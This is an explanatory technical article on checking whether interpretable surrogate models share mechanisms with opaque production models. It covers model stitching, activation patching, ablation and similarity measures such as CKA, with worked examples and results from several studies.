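# Validating interpretable surrogate models by stitching them into opaque ones

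## Interpretable surrogates, production models and what it means to share a mechanism

An interpretable surrogate is a model that people can read, offered as an explanation of another model that they cannot. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, a method from the mid-1990s that extracted decision trees from neural networks, among the early forms. The usual method is still to train a simple model, such as a tree or a list of rules, to mimic a complicated model's predictions. The complicated model is now often a large language model in daily use, called the production model.

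A surrogate is worth studying only if what people find in it is also true of the production model. Agreement between the two models' answers is weak evidence of this, because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. A stricter test is to join the models in the middle. Researchers learn a map from one model's internal states to the other's, run the resulting hybrid, and check whether it still works. It is hard to judge how much a working hybrid proves.

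### Layers, activations and the maps between them

A neural network with $L$ layers is a chain of functions, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write as $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$ in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. The activations of a layer with $D$ neurons on $N$ inputs form a table with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Comparing two networks at a layer means comparing two such tables.

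Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers contain several "heads", which move information from one token's vector to another's; MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token's vector separately. After layer $l$ the stream holds

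$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are the attention and MLP outputs at layer $k$. Since all layers communicate through this one sum, it is a natural place to cut a model in two.

A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix, $x \mapsto Wx$, so that each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. An affine map also adds a constant vector, $x \mapsto Wx + b$. These maps can translate between two networks, which rarely use the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. An engineer could rotate it, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect the twelfth number in one model's stream to correspond to the twelfth in another's, even if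 both models compute the same thing. Some translation is necessary, but a sufficiently flexible map can do part of the computation itself.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence measure how far apart predictions are. Cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, is the average penalty for predicting with probabilities $q$ when the answers follow $p$. KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, is the part of that penalty due to the mismatch between $q$ and $p$, and is zero exactly when they agree.

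### Interventions, ablation and circuits

Recording activations shows which ones accompany a behaviour, but to find out which ones cause it, researchers intervene by overwriting chosen activations while the model runs and letting everything downstream recompute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small logical device. B1 computes whether inputs A1 and A2 match, B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and the output C computes whether B1 and B2 match. Holding B2 at 1 cuts it off from A3 and A4, so any resulting change in C is an effect of B2. In language models, the substitute value usually comes from another prompt. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes this procedure, called activation patching, as running the model on one input, overwriting a component's activation with its value on a contrasting input,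 and measuring how much the output changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of doing this: replacing the component's activations with zeros, with their average over many prompts (mean ablation), or with its activations from another prompt (resampling). The choice matters because the remaining components then compute from altered inputs. On a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large candidate explanations and measured how often a KL-based score ranked the worse one higher. This happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros.

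The candidates in that experiment were circuits, which are small sets of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually legible example from a model trained on Python code. The model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this task has 12 nodes (single neurons and channels) and 9 edges (nonzero weights). An early MLP layer computes two numbers for each token, one for whether it is a quotation mark and one for whether the mark is single or double. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) sets two conditions for such a circuit. It should be sufficient, meaning that the behaviour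 survives when everything else is removed, and necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails when the circuit is removed.

### Why anyone builds a surrogate

Ordinary "dense" networks are hard to read this way because each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to serve many unrelated functions at once. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that interpreting a large model takes too many resources to be practical, but that an analysis of a small model could stand in for it if both were shown to implement the same algorithm. Outsiders also often lack access to the large model. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) observe in *Surrogate Fidelity* that most providers of leading models expose, at best, the probabilities of a handful of likely tokens.

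Deploying the readable model in place of the opaque one would avoid the problem, but at present it takes too much compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their readable transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability.

There are two main kinds of surrogate. The first is a separate interpretable model that runs from input to output on its own, such as a decision tree or a weight-sparse transformer, in which training forces nearly all connections to zero so that people can trace the rest. The second is a set of interpretable parts substituted into the production model. For instance, a transcoder is a wide layer with few units active at a time that replaces one MLP layer while the rest of the model runs as usual.

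A separate network may be readable from end to end and still be unrelated to how the production model works, so it needs an argument that links the two. A substituted part is linked to that model from the start, because the surrounding layers must work with its output. But Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from learned units of this sort hide computations that nobody fully understands, and may partly reflect the chosen units rather than the model's own mechanisms.

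### Four claims about two models

"These two models work alike" can mean at least four things, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for another. In rising order of strength:

- Same outputs: given the same input, the models return the same answer, or nearly the same probabilities.
- Similar geometry: inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's.
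- Usable activations: after some translation, the later layers of one model can do their job from the activations of the other.
- Matching interventions: changing a part of one model has the same effect as making the matching change to the matching part of the other.

Ordinary testing supports the claim that a surrogate and a production model give the same outputs. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, call this the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, since infinitely many algorithms agree on any finite set of inputs. In one of their examples, a program that searches for the largest whole number $x$ satisfying $2^n - 7 = x^2$ gives the same answer, within the search range, as a program that simply returns 181.

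Large models also agree more on their answers than on how the input affects those answers. Chlenski and colleagues gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and correlated confidence between each pair of models. The median squared correlation was 0.72. When they deleted one sentence at a time and correlated the resulting changes in confidence, the median fell to 0.45. Even the 0.72 somewhat overstates how similar the models are. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation in confidence was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer, so much of their agreement came from both answering correctly.

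Similar geometry is a claim about the models' activations, but it is little evidence of how the models use them. Klabunde and colleagues stress that models with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations, and that similar-looking activations can lead to different outputs. Not every one of the four claims therefore implies the one before it. Usable activations is again a claim about function, namely what a second model can do with the first one's internal state. Matching interventions goes further, because it covers states that the models never reach by themselves. It is the closest of the four to what people ordinarily mean by a shared mechanism, and the theory of causal abstraction defines it formally for an algorithm and a network.

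The intended use of a surrogate determines what it must have in common with the production model. If the surrogate is only used to predict the production model's answers on familiar inputs, matching outputs may be enough. If someone wants to edit the surrogate to predict what the same edit would do to the production model, interventions must also have matching effects in both models.

### Two ways to sort a list

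A pair of textbook programs shows how far apart these claims can be. Both put three numbers in order in two steps.

Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place. In its second step it puts the remaining two in order and never looks at first place again. Insertion sort takes the second number and puts it in order relative to the first; in its second step it takes the third number and slots it into the pair. On every list the two programs give the same output. After one step, this is what they hold:

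| Input | Selection sort after step one | Insertion sort after step one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 |
| 2 1 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 3 1 2 | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 |
| 2 3 1 | 1 3 2 | 2 3 1 |
| 3 2 1 | 1 2 3 | 2 3 1 |

In four of the six cases even the internal states are identical, but an intervention can still distinguish the programs. Suppose both start on 3 1 2, and we overwrite the first number with a 9 when each holds 1 3 2. Selection sort treats first place as settled and returns 9 2 3. Insertion sort inserts the 2 in front of the pair 9 3 and returns 2 9 3. The same change has different effects because the programs process the same state differently.

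If insertion sort takes over the list after one step of selection sort, it finishes correctly on all six inputs. When selection sort takes over after one step of insertion sort, it fails on 2 3 1 and 3 2 1, returning 2 1 3 for both. Usable activations can therefore hold perfectly in one direction and fail in the other, and neither result establishes matching interventions.

Trained networks differ in comparable ways. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small transformers in which two attention heads divide the range of numbers between them, and others in which both heads cover the whole range and one slightly corrects the other. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer when larger models recall a country's capital. Three models from one family did the task with at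 least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed exactly three.

Whether such differences count depends on the level of description. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two algorithms for modular addition (adding as on a clock face), one of which has to multiply its inputs while the other needs only absolute values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found a single, more abstract algorithm in networks of both types. Both findings can be right because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Similarly, selection sort and insertion sort are the same program if described only as rearranging a list step by step. A claim that two models share a mechanism is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how fine a difference would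 refute it.

### When a test certifies a shared mechanism

Here, a test certifies a shared mechanism only if, over a stated set of alternatives and inputs, it would have failed had the mechanisms differed. The two sorting programs produce the same outputs by different steps, so comparing their outputs cannot certify that they share a mechanism. Overwriting the first number with a 9 does distinguish them, so passing that test would rule out this particular pair of programs.

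He and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. Let $\theta$ be the actual mechanism and $\theta'$ any mechanism that would make the claim false. An experiment $a$ fixes what to set, where to intervene and what to record, and it yields results with distribution $P^a_\theta$. If the experimenter devotes a share $w_a$ of the trials to experiment $a$, the evidence per trial against the most similar false alternative is, at best,

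$$D^* = \max_{w} \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right).$$

When $D^*$ is zero, some false alternative is indistinguishable from the truth, so no amount of data can certify the claim. When $D^*$ is positive, certifying the claim with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ takes at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average, or about 30 when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.1$.

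Whether an experiment can tell two models apart can depend on which parts of them it can access. He and his colleagues built a network with feedback loops and a simple chain without any, and the two give outputs with exactly the same probabilities at the moment the answer appears. Experiments that only set the input and read that output therefore cannot distinguish them ($D^* = 0$). Recording one interior unit as well brings the odds between the two models to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

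A surrogate needs to be tested against serious alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent social emotion in a dead fish, collects cases in which interpretability methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A method provides very little validation if its results don't distinguish a trained network from a random one. Passing that comparison is still a low bar for a surrogate, because the most likely alternative is a competent model that solves the task another way. The test inputs also need to be chosen carefully. Testing the sorting programs only on lists that do not end in 1 would have shown identical states after the first step every time.

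### The stitched network

The check at issue takes the claim of usable activations and tests it directly. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, ask whether network B can achieve its task using the representations of network A. To find out, they cut both networks at a layer. Call the early part of the front model $R_A$, which turns an input into activations, and the late part of the end model $T_B$, which turns activations into an output. A stitching layer $S$, often a single affine map, goes between them, and the stitched network is

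$$F(x) = T_B(S(R_A(x))).$$

Both original networks stay frozen, and only the stitching map $S$ is trained. Either the surrogate or the production model can come first, and a pair of maps at the same layer, one for each direction, is called a bridge. A stitch passes if the stitched network performs about as well as the end model alone. The pass is false if the two models work differently. For example, insertion sort can finish sorting a list that selection sort has partly sorted, even though the two algorithms use different methods.

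## How a stitching layer is trained and scored

The two cuts in a stitched network need not be at the same depth. If $R_A^{(i)}$ stands for the first $i$ layers of the front model and $T_B^{(j)}$ for the layers of the end model after layer $j$, the network with the stitching map $S$ between them computes

$$F_{ij}(x) = T_B^{(j)}\big(S(R_A^{(i)}(x))\big).$$

The experimenter fits $S$ on one set of inputs and scores the stitched network on another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, express the result as a stitching penalty. With $f_B$ for the intact end model, $\mathcal{L}$ for its error on the task and $\mathcal{S}$ for the family of maps allowed,

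$$\text{penalty}_{ij} = \min_{S \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(T_B^{(j)} \circ S \circ R_A^{(i)}\big) - \mathcal{L}(f_B).$$

If $\mathcal{L}$ is the share of wrong answers, a penalty of 3% means that swapping in the front model's early layers lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly for a deep network, so experimenters use the best map that gradient descent (adjusting the weights in small steps that lower the loss) finds.

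Scoring on fresh inputs matters because the map is large. A linear map between two layers of 4,096 neurons has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers. A good fit on the training inputs means nothing when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. Klabunde and colleagues relay the warning that a linear map can then turn almost any table of activations into any other.

### Training on outputs or on activations

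Task-loss matching trains $S$ on what comes out of the whole stitched network. With hard labels, the target for input $x_n$ is the correct answer $y_n$. With soft labels, it is the full set of probabilities that the intact end model assigns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log F(x_n)_{y_n}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{c} f_B(x_n)_c \log F(x_n)_c.$$

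A stitching layer can be trained on hard labels, which teach the hybrid to solve the task, or on soft labels, which teach it to imitate the end model, including its mistakes. Imitation seems closer to what validating a surrogate requires, though Csiszárik and colleagues tried both kinds of label on image classifiers and found that the results were very highly correlated.

Direct matching fits the stitching layer to the activations and ignores the outputs. Given the front model's activations $H_A$ and the end model's activations $H_B$ on the same inputs, it finds the matrix $W$ that minimises the summed squared differences $\|H_A W - H_B\|_F^2$. For a linear map, this can be solved exactly without gradient descent by $W = H_A^{+} H_B$, where $H_A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H_A$, which generalises the inverse to non-square matrices.

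The two approaches can produce completely different maps. Suppose both models hold the same two uncorrelated numbers, with variances 1 and 100, but the end model's later layers use only the first, and the map can pass on just one direction. Direct matching keeps the second number because that reproduces 99% of the variance, and the stitched network fails. Task-loss matching keeps the first number, and the stitched network works perfectly even though the map reproduces only 1% of the variance.

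Real networks show the same pattern. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions, task-loss matching beat direct matching. In another experiment, they started from the best direct match and trained on the task loss, which improved the stitched network but moved its mapped activations further from the end model's own. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) reports a similar result for maps that compensate for an upside-down image inside a classifier. From the third convolutional layer on, maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely, but maps trained on the classification loss produced far fewer errors.

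Direct matching therefore penalises differences that don't affect the end model's output. Task-loss matching avoids this, but it can train the stitching layer to output activations that the end model would never produce, which is one way to get a false pass.

### The family of maps

The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ matters at least as much as the loss. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if the front model's activations still determine the input, a perfect map always exists: recover the input, then run the end model's own early layers on it. A stitch is therefore informative only if the map is too simple to do this. The usual families, from narrow to wide, are these:

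| Family | What the map can do | Best direct match |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder neurons | Found by an assignment algorithm |
| Orthogonal | Rotate and reflect, keeping all distances | $UV^\top$, where $H_A^\top H_B = U\Sigma V^\top$ |
| Linear of rank $k$ | Pass on at most $k$ directions | $H_A^{+}H_B V_k V_k^\top$ |
| Linear | Form any weighted sums | $H_A^{+}H_B$ |
| Affine | Form weighted sums and add a constant | As for linear, with a column of ones added to $H_A$ |

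Here $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. $V_k$ holds the $k$ directions in which the fitted activations are largest. The rank-$k$ family does not fit into the table's order, because an orthogonal map passes on every direction, while a rank-$k$ map passes on at most $k$.

Permutations are too restrictive to align most pairs of networks. Csiszárik and colleagues pushed the entries of the stitching matrix towards zero to test how close the neurons come to matching one-to-one. Once 80–90% of the entries were zero, accuracy under direct matching dropped sharply, although task-loss matching still found a usable map. A neuron in one network therefore usually corresponds to a mixture of neurons in the other. At later layers, however, the best orthogonal map (essentially a rotation) did as well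 as the best unrestricted linear one.

Image networks hold a vector of numbers, called channels, at every position of a grid laid over the picture. The standard stitching layer is a $1 \times 1$ convolution, which applies one affine map to the channels at each position and cannot move information across the image. The equivalent in a transformer acts on each token's vector separately. Bansal and colleagues chose this family because the map can be merged into a neighbouring layer, so the stitched network has the same architecture as the originals. They also tried wider convolutions, up to $9 \times 9$, between two networks of the same design, and the test error hardly changed.

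### Starting point, layers and score

The result of task-loss matching can depend on where training starts. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the same stitch 100 times, 50 from random maps and 50 from the pseudoinverse solution. Most runs reached similar accuracy, but some of the random starts got stuck at poor maps, while the pseudoinverse starts did consistently well.

Successful maps between the same two models can differ. The same researchers kept maps that preserved at least 80% of the end model's accuracy and tested weighted averages of pairs. In a small ten-layer network, the averages also worked at most layers, but not at the first three. Several different maps work at those layers, so it would be a mistake to read one trained map as the true correspondence between the models' parts.

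The experimenter also has to pick $i$ and $j$. For two networks of the same design, the usual choice is $i = j$. For networks of different depths, it is layers at about the same fraction of the depth. These choices are mostly convention. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, fitted linear maps between every pair of layers in two 32-layer language models, and the layer with the same number was the most predictable in only 3 of 32 cases.

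A stitch at a middle layer is a stronger test than one near the input or output. As a control, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network with random weights as the front model. The penalty was high at deep layers but low at early ones, so a pass after the first few layers barely distinguishes a trained network from a random one. A pass near the output also shows little, because the front model has already done nearly all the computation.

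The last choice is how to score the stitched network. Most studies report its accuracy, often as a percentage of the end model's. This can hide a lot of disagreement. If the end model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the stitched network is wrong on a different 10%, their accuracies are equal, but they give different answers on 20% of inputs. A stricter score compares their outputs on each input, either by counting matching answers or, more strictly still, by comparing the full probabilities with cross-entropy or KL divergence. The stricter scores are preferable for a surrogate because the experiment tests whether the stitched network behaves like one particular model.

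### The first results, in image recognition

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers and called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs", after the convolutional neural networks (CNNs) they were built from. Their end model was AlexNet, an image classifier whose first answer is wrong for 43% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced AlexNet's early layers with those of three other networks in turn. The first was also trained on ImageNet, the second on Places, a collection of scene photographs, and the third on a mixture of the two. They trained the stitching layer with hard labels. The table gives the share of wrong first answers.

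| Stitched after | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on the mixture | Front trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Layer 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Layer 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Joining the networks without any translation gave an error rate above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi inferred that the first two layers are generic image codes, interchangeable between networks, and that the fifth is more specific to the task. The inference about the task is reasonable, since the penalty grew fastest for the network that had learned a different task. The later control with random weights seems to weaken the claim about the first two layers, because layers can also be interchangeable when the rest of the network can work with almost any reasonable input.

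Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether every successful network works in its own way, which they call the "snowflakes" view, or all successful networks resemble each other. They call the second view the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after the happy families in the first line of Tolstoy's novel. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using several designs that included a vision transformer. The stitched hybrids lost at most about 3 points of accuracy, whichever layer was used. They also took networks that had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, with only a simple classifier trained on top, and stitched them into a network trained on labelled data. Those hybrids lost at most about 5 points.

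Better front models could improve weaker end models. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network helped a narrow one, but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues inferred that good networks learn the same kind of representation at different levels of quality. They conjectured that nearly any two networks from the same training procedure can be stitched at every layer.

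That conclusion is stronger than the measurements support. They show only that the end model can use the front model's activations for the task the end model learned. That standard can be easy to meet in the first half of a network. In one of the paper's experiments, early layers from a front model trained only to tell animals from objects worked about as well as those from a network trained on all ten classes. So did early layers from a front model trained with half of its labels replaced at random. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early layers may develop general-purpose features whatever the labels are. If so, a low penalty at those layers is not evidence that two models have learned to do the same thing.

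Csiszárik and colleagues, working independently in the same year, compared the two kinds of training on three image network designs. Task-loss matching kept nearly all of the accuracy of ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier. Direct matching was clearly less accurate. Its accuracy collapsed at several layers but stayed fairly high at many others. The worst task-loss stitch, after the first layer of ResNet-20, kept 80% of the end model's accuracy. Wider networks stitched better. Every pair they tested could be matched, and they concluded that matchability is a robust property of common vision models. If every competent pair passes this test, it is of limited use for deciding whether a particular surrogate is faithful.

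### Larger models

The early studies stitched small networks trained on the same or similar data. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stitched large vision models that differed in their data and training goals. These included DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text, each with 24 layers. The task was to classify satellite photographs, and the stitching map was a small two-layer network.

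The standard methods worked poorly, especially when the cut was near the input. When DINOv2 supplied the first two layers and SigLIP2 the rest, training on the task loss gave 25.1% accuracy. The intact models, each with a simple classifier on top, reached 46.7% and 53.5%. Training to match activations at the cut brought the mapped activations very close to the end model's, but the small remaining errors grew through the later layers.

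Mai and colleagues then tried a third loss, which they call final feature matching. It trains the map so that the activations at the end of the stitched network match those at the end of the intact end model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big\| T_B(S(R_A(x_n))) - T_B(R_B(x_n)) \big\|^2,$$

where $T_B$ now stops at the end model's last layer of activations. With this as a first stage and the task loss as a second, accuracy at layer 2 rose from 25.1% to 51.7%. At layer 22, where the task loss alone already worked, it rose from 68.6% to 71.8%.

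The hybrid scored 71.8%, while its parents scored 46.7% and 53.5%. The map may have produced this gain by adapting the hybrid to the task, since it was trained on satellite photographs and the parents' frozen layers were not. To check this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of map into a single model at the same layer. These self-stitched controls reached 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, so most of the gain comes from adaptation, and joining the two models adds 2 or 3 points. Mai and colleagues take the extra points as a sign that the models have complementary strengths, which is useful for building a better classifier. The higher accuracy is a problem for validation, though, because a hybrid that outperforms the end model is no longer behaving like it, and its accuracy cannot show how alike the two parents are.

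In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar compatibility between models that predict how a simulated environment will change. They used small trained networks to join pairs of frozen predictors and found that several pairs could still plan with limited loss of performance.

Results for language models are more mixed. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps from the final activations of one model to those of another, then used the second model's output head (the last matrix, which turns activations into scores for each possible next token) to produce text. Some pairs produced coherent answers and others produced nonsense. Among 23 pairs in which both models had at least 4 billion parameters, answer quality correlated at 0.898 with how often the two models split text into tokens at the same places.

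Gorbett and Jana also gave the hybrids 100 multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself, and a tiny Gemma model scored 22%. A hybrid that passed Qwen's activations to Gemma's output head scored 68%. Gemma alone did about as well as guessing, so nearly all of the hybrid's competence must have come from Qwen. Gorbett and Jana rightly treat such results as a fact about the output space and not as evidence of shared reasoning.

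In Gorbett and Jana's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, maps fitted a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through gave 0% accuracy in both directions, and only maps at the last layer or two worked. These results do not establish that the middle layers are incompatible. Gorbett and Jana describe decoding the mapped activations through the target's output head, and do not mention running the target's remaining layers first. If those layers were skipped, these were not stitched networks in the sense used here. A model's own halfway activations may also decode to nonsense when its second half doesn't run.

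Kotama and colleagues did run the remaining layers. They joined two frozen language models of about 7 billion parameters: Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. They chose a favourable case, with the same tokens, depth and width. Their map, which they call an adapter, has an encoder and a decoder for each model. Training asks it to reconstruct each model's activations and to give both models the same internal code for the same token. It never sees the task loss. On elementary science questions with a chance level of about 25%, Pythia scored 65.3% and RWKV 61.8%. The hybrids scored as follows:

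| Layers taken from the front model | RWKV in front, Pythia behind | Pythia in front, RWKV behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.6% | 62.2% |
| 9 | 59.0% | 57.3% |
| 17 | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 59.6% |

Skipping straight from Pythia's fifth layer to its output head gave only 26.8%, so RWKV's later layers contributed substantially to the hybrid's 62.2%. Quite different kinds of language model can therefore be stitched together mid-network, with some loss of performance. Such stitches are also fragile. The adapter was trained only on short instructions and their answers, and on Wikipedia text the same hybrid had a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better) of 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia.

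### What a failed stitch shows

A stitch that works proves that the chosen family of maps contains a working one. If the stitch fails, the models may really differ, or training may have missed a good map, since it tries only some of the maps in the family. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore call stitched performance a lower bound.

Poor training of the stitching layer is a common cause of low scores. At layer 2, the score for the stitch between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 rose from 25.1% to 51.7% with the same models, layer and kind of map. Anyone who had stopped at 25.1% would have wrongly concluded that the models were deeply incompatible there. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back through 22 frozen layers, which would make early stitches the most likely to fail for this reason.

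Their self-stitched controls point the same way. With a map inserted after layer 6, DINOv2 joined to itself scored 41.5%, and SigLIP2 joined to itself 50.5%. Both are below the intact models' 46.7% and 53.5%, although a map that changed nothing would have lost nothing. Two copies of one model cannot differ in mechanism, so the shortfall must come from the map or its training. Kotama and colleagues ran the same kind of control. Passing Pythia's own activations through the adapter and back into Pythia after 17 layers cut its score from 65.3% to 57.4%. The hybrid with RWKV in front lost 16.7 points at that depth, so nearly half as large a loss appears with no second model involved. (The rest is not all due to translation either, because RWKV is the weaker model.)

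The family of maps can also be too narrow. After the same two-stage training, a linear map at layer 2 from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 gave 26.1%, about half of what the two-layer map achieved. In Kotama and colleagues' experiments, replacing the adapter with an affine map lowered results by 8 to 23 points when RWKV was the front model, but made little difference when Pythia was. The training data can also cause failures. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced perplexity on that text from 45.0 to 21.7, so part of that failure came from the data used to train the adapter, not from the two models.

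Direct matching with a linear map is a partial exception, since its solution is exact. If the best fit is poor, no linear map reproduces the end model's activations on those inputs. But the end model may never use the part that the map misses, so the stitch could have worked anyway.

Stitching sometimes fails because of the models rather than the training method. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, a narrow network could not replace the early layers of a wide one, though the reverse swap worked. Mai and colleagues found that CLIP, the weakest of their vision models, did badly as a front model and well as an end model. In both cases, the weaker front model had probably discarded information that the end model needed, which no stitching layer can restore. Success in the opposite direction makes this explanation more credible, because it shows that the training method can work on that pair.

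A failed stitch should count against a surrogate only after some checks. The production model should stitch to itself at the same layer with almost no loss, and ideally also to a second copy trained from a different random start. The map should have been trained from several starting points, including the pseudoinverse solution. If the cut is early, training should also have included a first stage of final feature matching. If these controls pass and the surrogate still fails, its activations most likely lack something the production model's later layers rely on, or hold it in a form the chosen maps cannot extract.

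## Similarity measures that compare activations without joining the models

The trained map causes much of the difficulty in interpreting a stitching result. Similarity measures train nothing, so they take less computation. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs and records the activations of one layer from each in two tables, $X$ and $Y$. After subtracting each column's mean so that only differences between inputs count, the researcher computes a single number from the two tables. This number is evidence about similar geometry, the second of the four claims.

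### Three measures and a small example

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is usually the average of these correlations. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the activations.

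Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the error left over by the best orthogonal direct match. With both tables scaled to overall size 1, its square is

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = 2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. It runs from 0 to 2. If one table is narrower, columns of zeros make up the difference.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most widely used of the three. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. It measures how similar each pair of inputs looks inside one model, does the same for the other model, and compares the two sets of similarities. The linear version is

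$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

which is 1 when the tables are identical up to rotation and overall scale.

Suppose the production model's layer has two neurons, the surrogate's has one, and there are three inputs:

| Input | Production neuron 1 | Production neuron 2 | Surrogate neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

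Every column already has mean zero. $X^\top Y$ has entries 2 and 0, so the numerator is 4. $X^\top X$ has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$, and $Y^\top Y$ is 2. CKA is therefore $4/(6.32 \times 2) \approx 0.32$. The surrogate reproduces neuron 1 perfectly, but neuron 2 varies more, which lowers the score.

Halving neuron 2's activation and doubling the next layer's weight on it doesn't change what the production model computes, yet CKA rises to 0.80 and the squared Procrustes distance falls from 1.00 to 0.49. CCA gives a perfect 1 in both cases, but this is uninformative because, with three inputs, some weighted sum of the two production neurons will match any surrogate neuron.

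### What leaves each score unchanged

| Change to one model's activations | CCA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder, rotate or reflect | same | same | same |
| Add a constant vector | same | same | same |
| Multiply everything by one number | same | same | same |
| Rescale neurons separately, or apply another invertible linear map | same | changes | changes |

According to Klabunde and colleagues, a similarity measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. Two features of interpretable surrogates make this requirement hard to meet.

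Kornblith and colleagues showed that no measure with CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations can detect meaningful similarity when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. A surrogate with 10,000 units per layer therefore needs well over 10,000 inputs for its CCA score to be meaningful. Procrustes distance and CKA work better when the widths differ, although greater width also raises the CKA score that two unrelated models get by chance.

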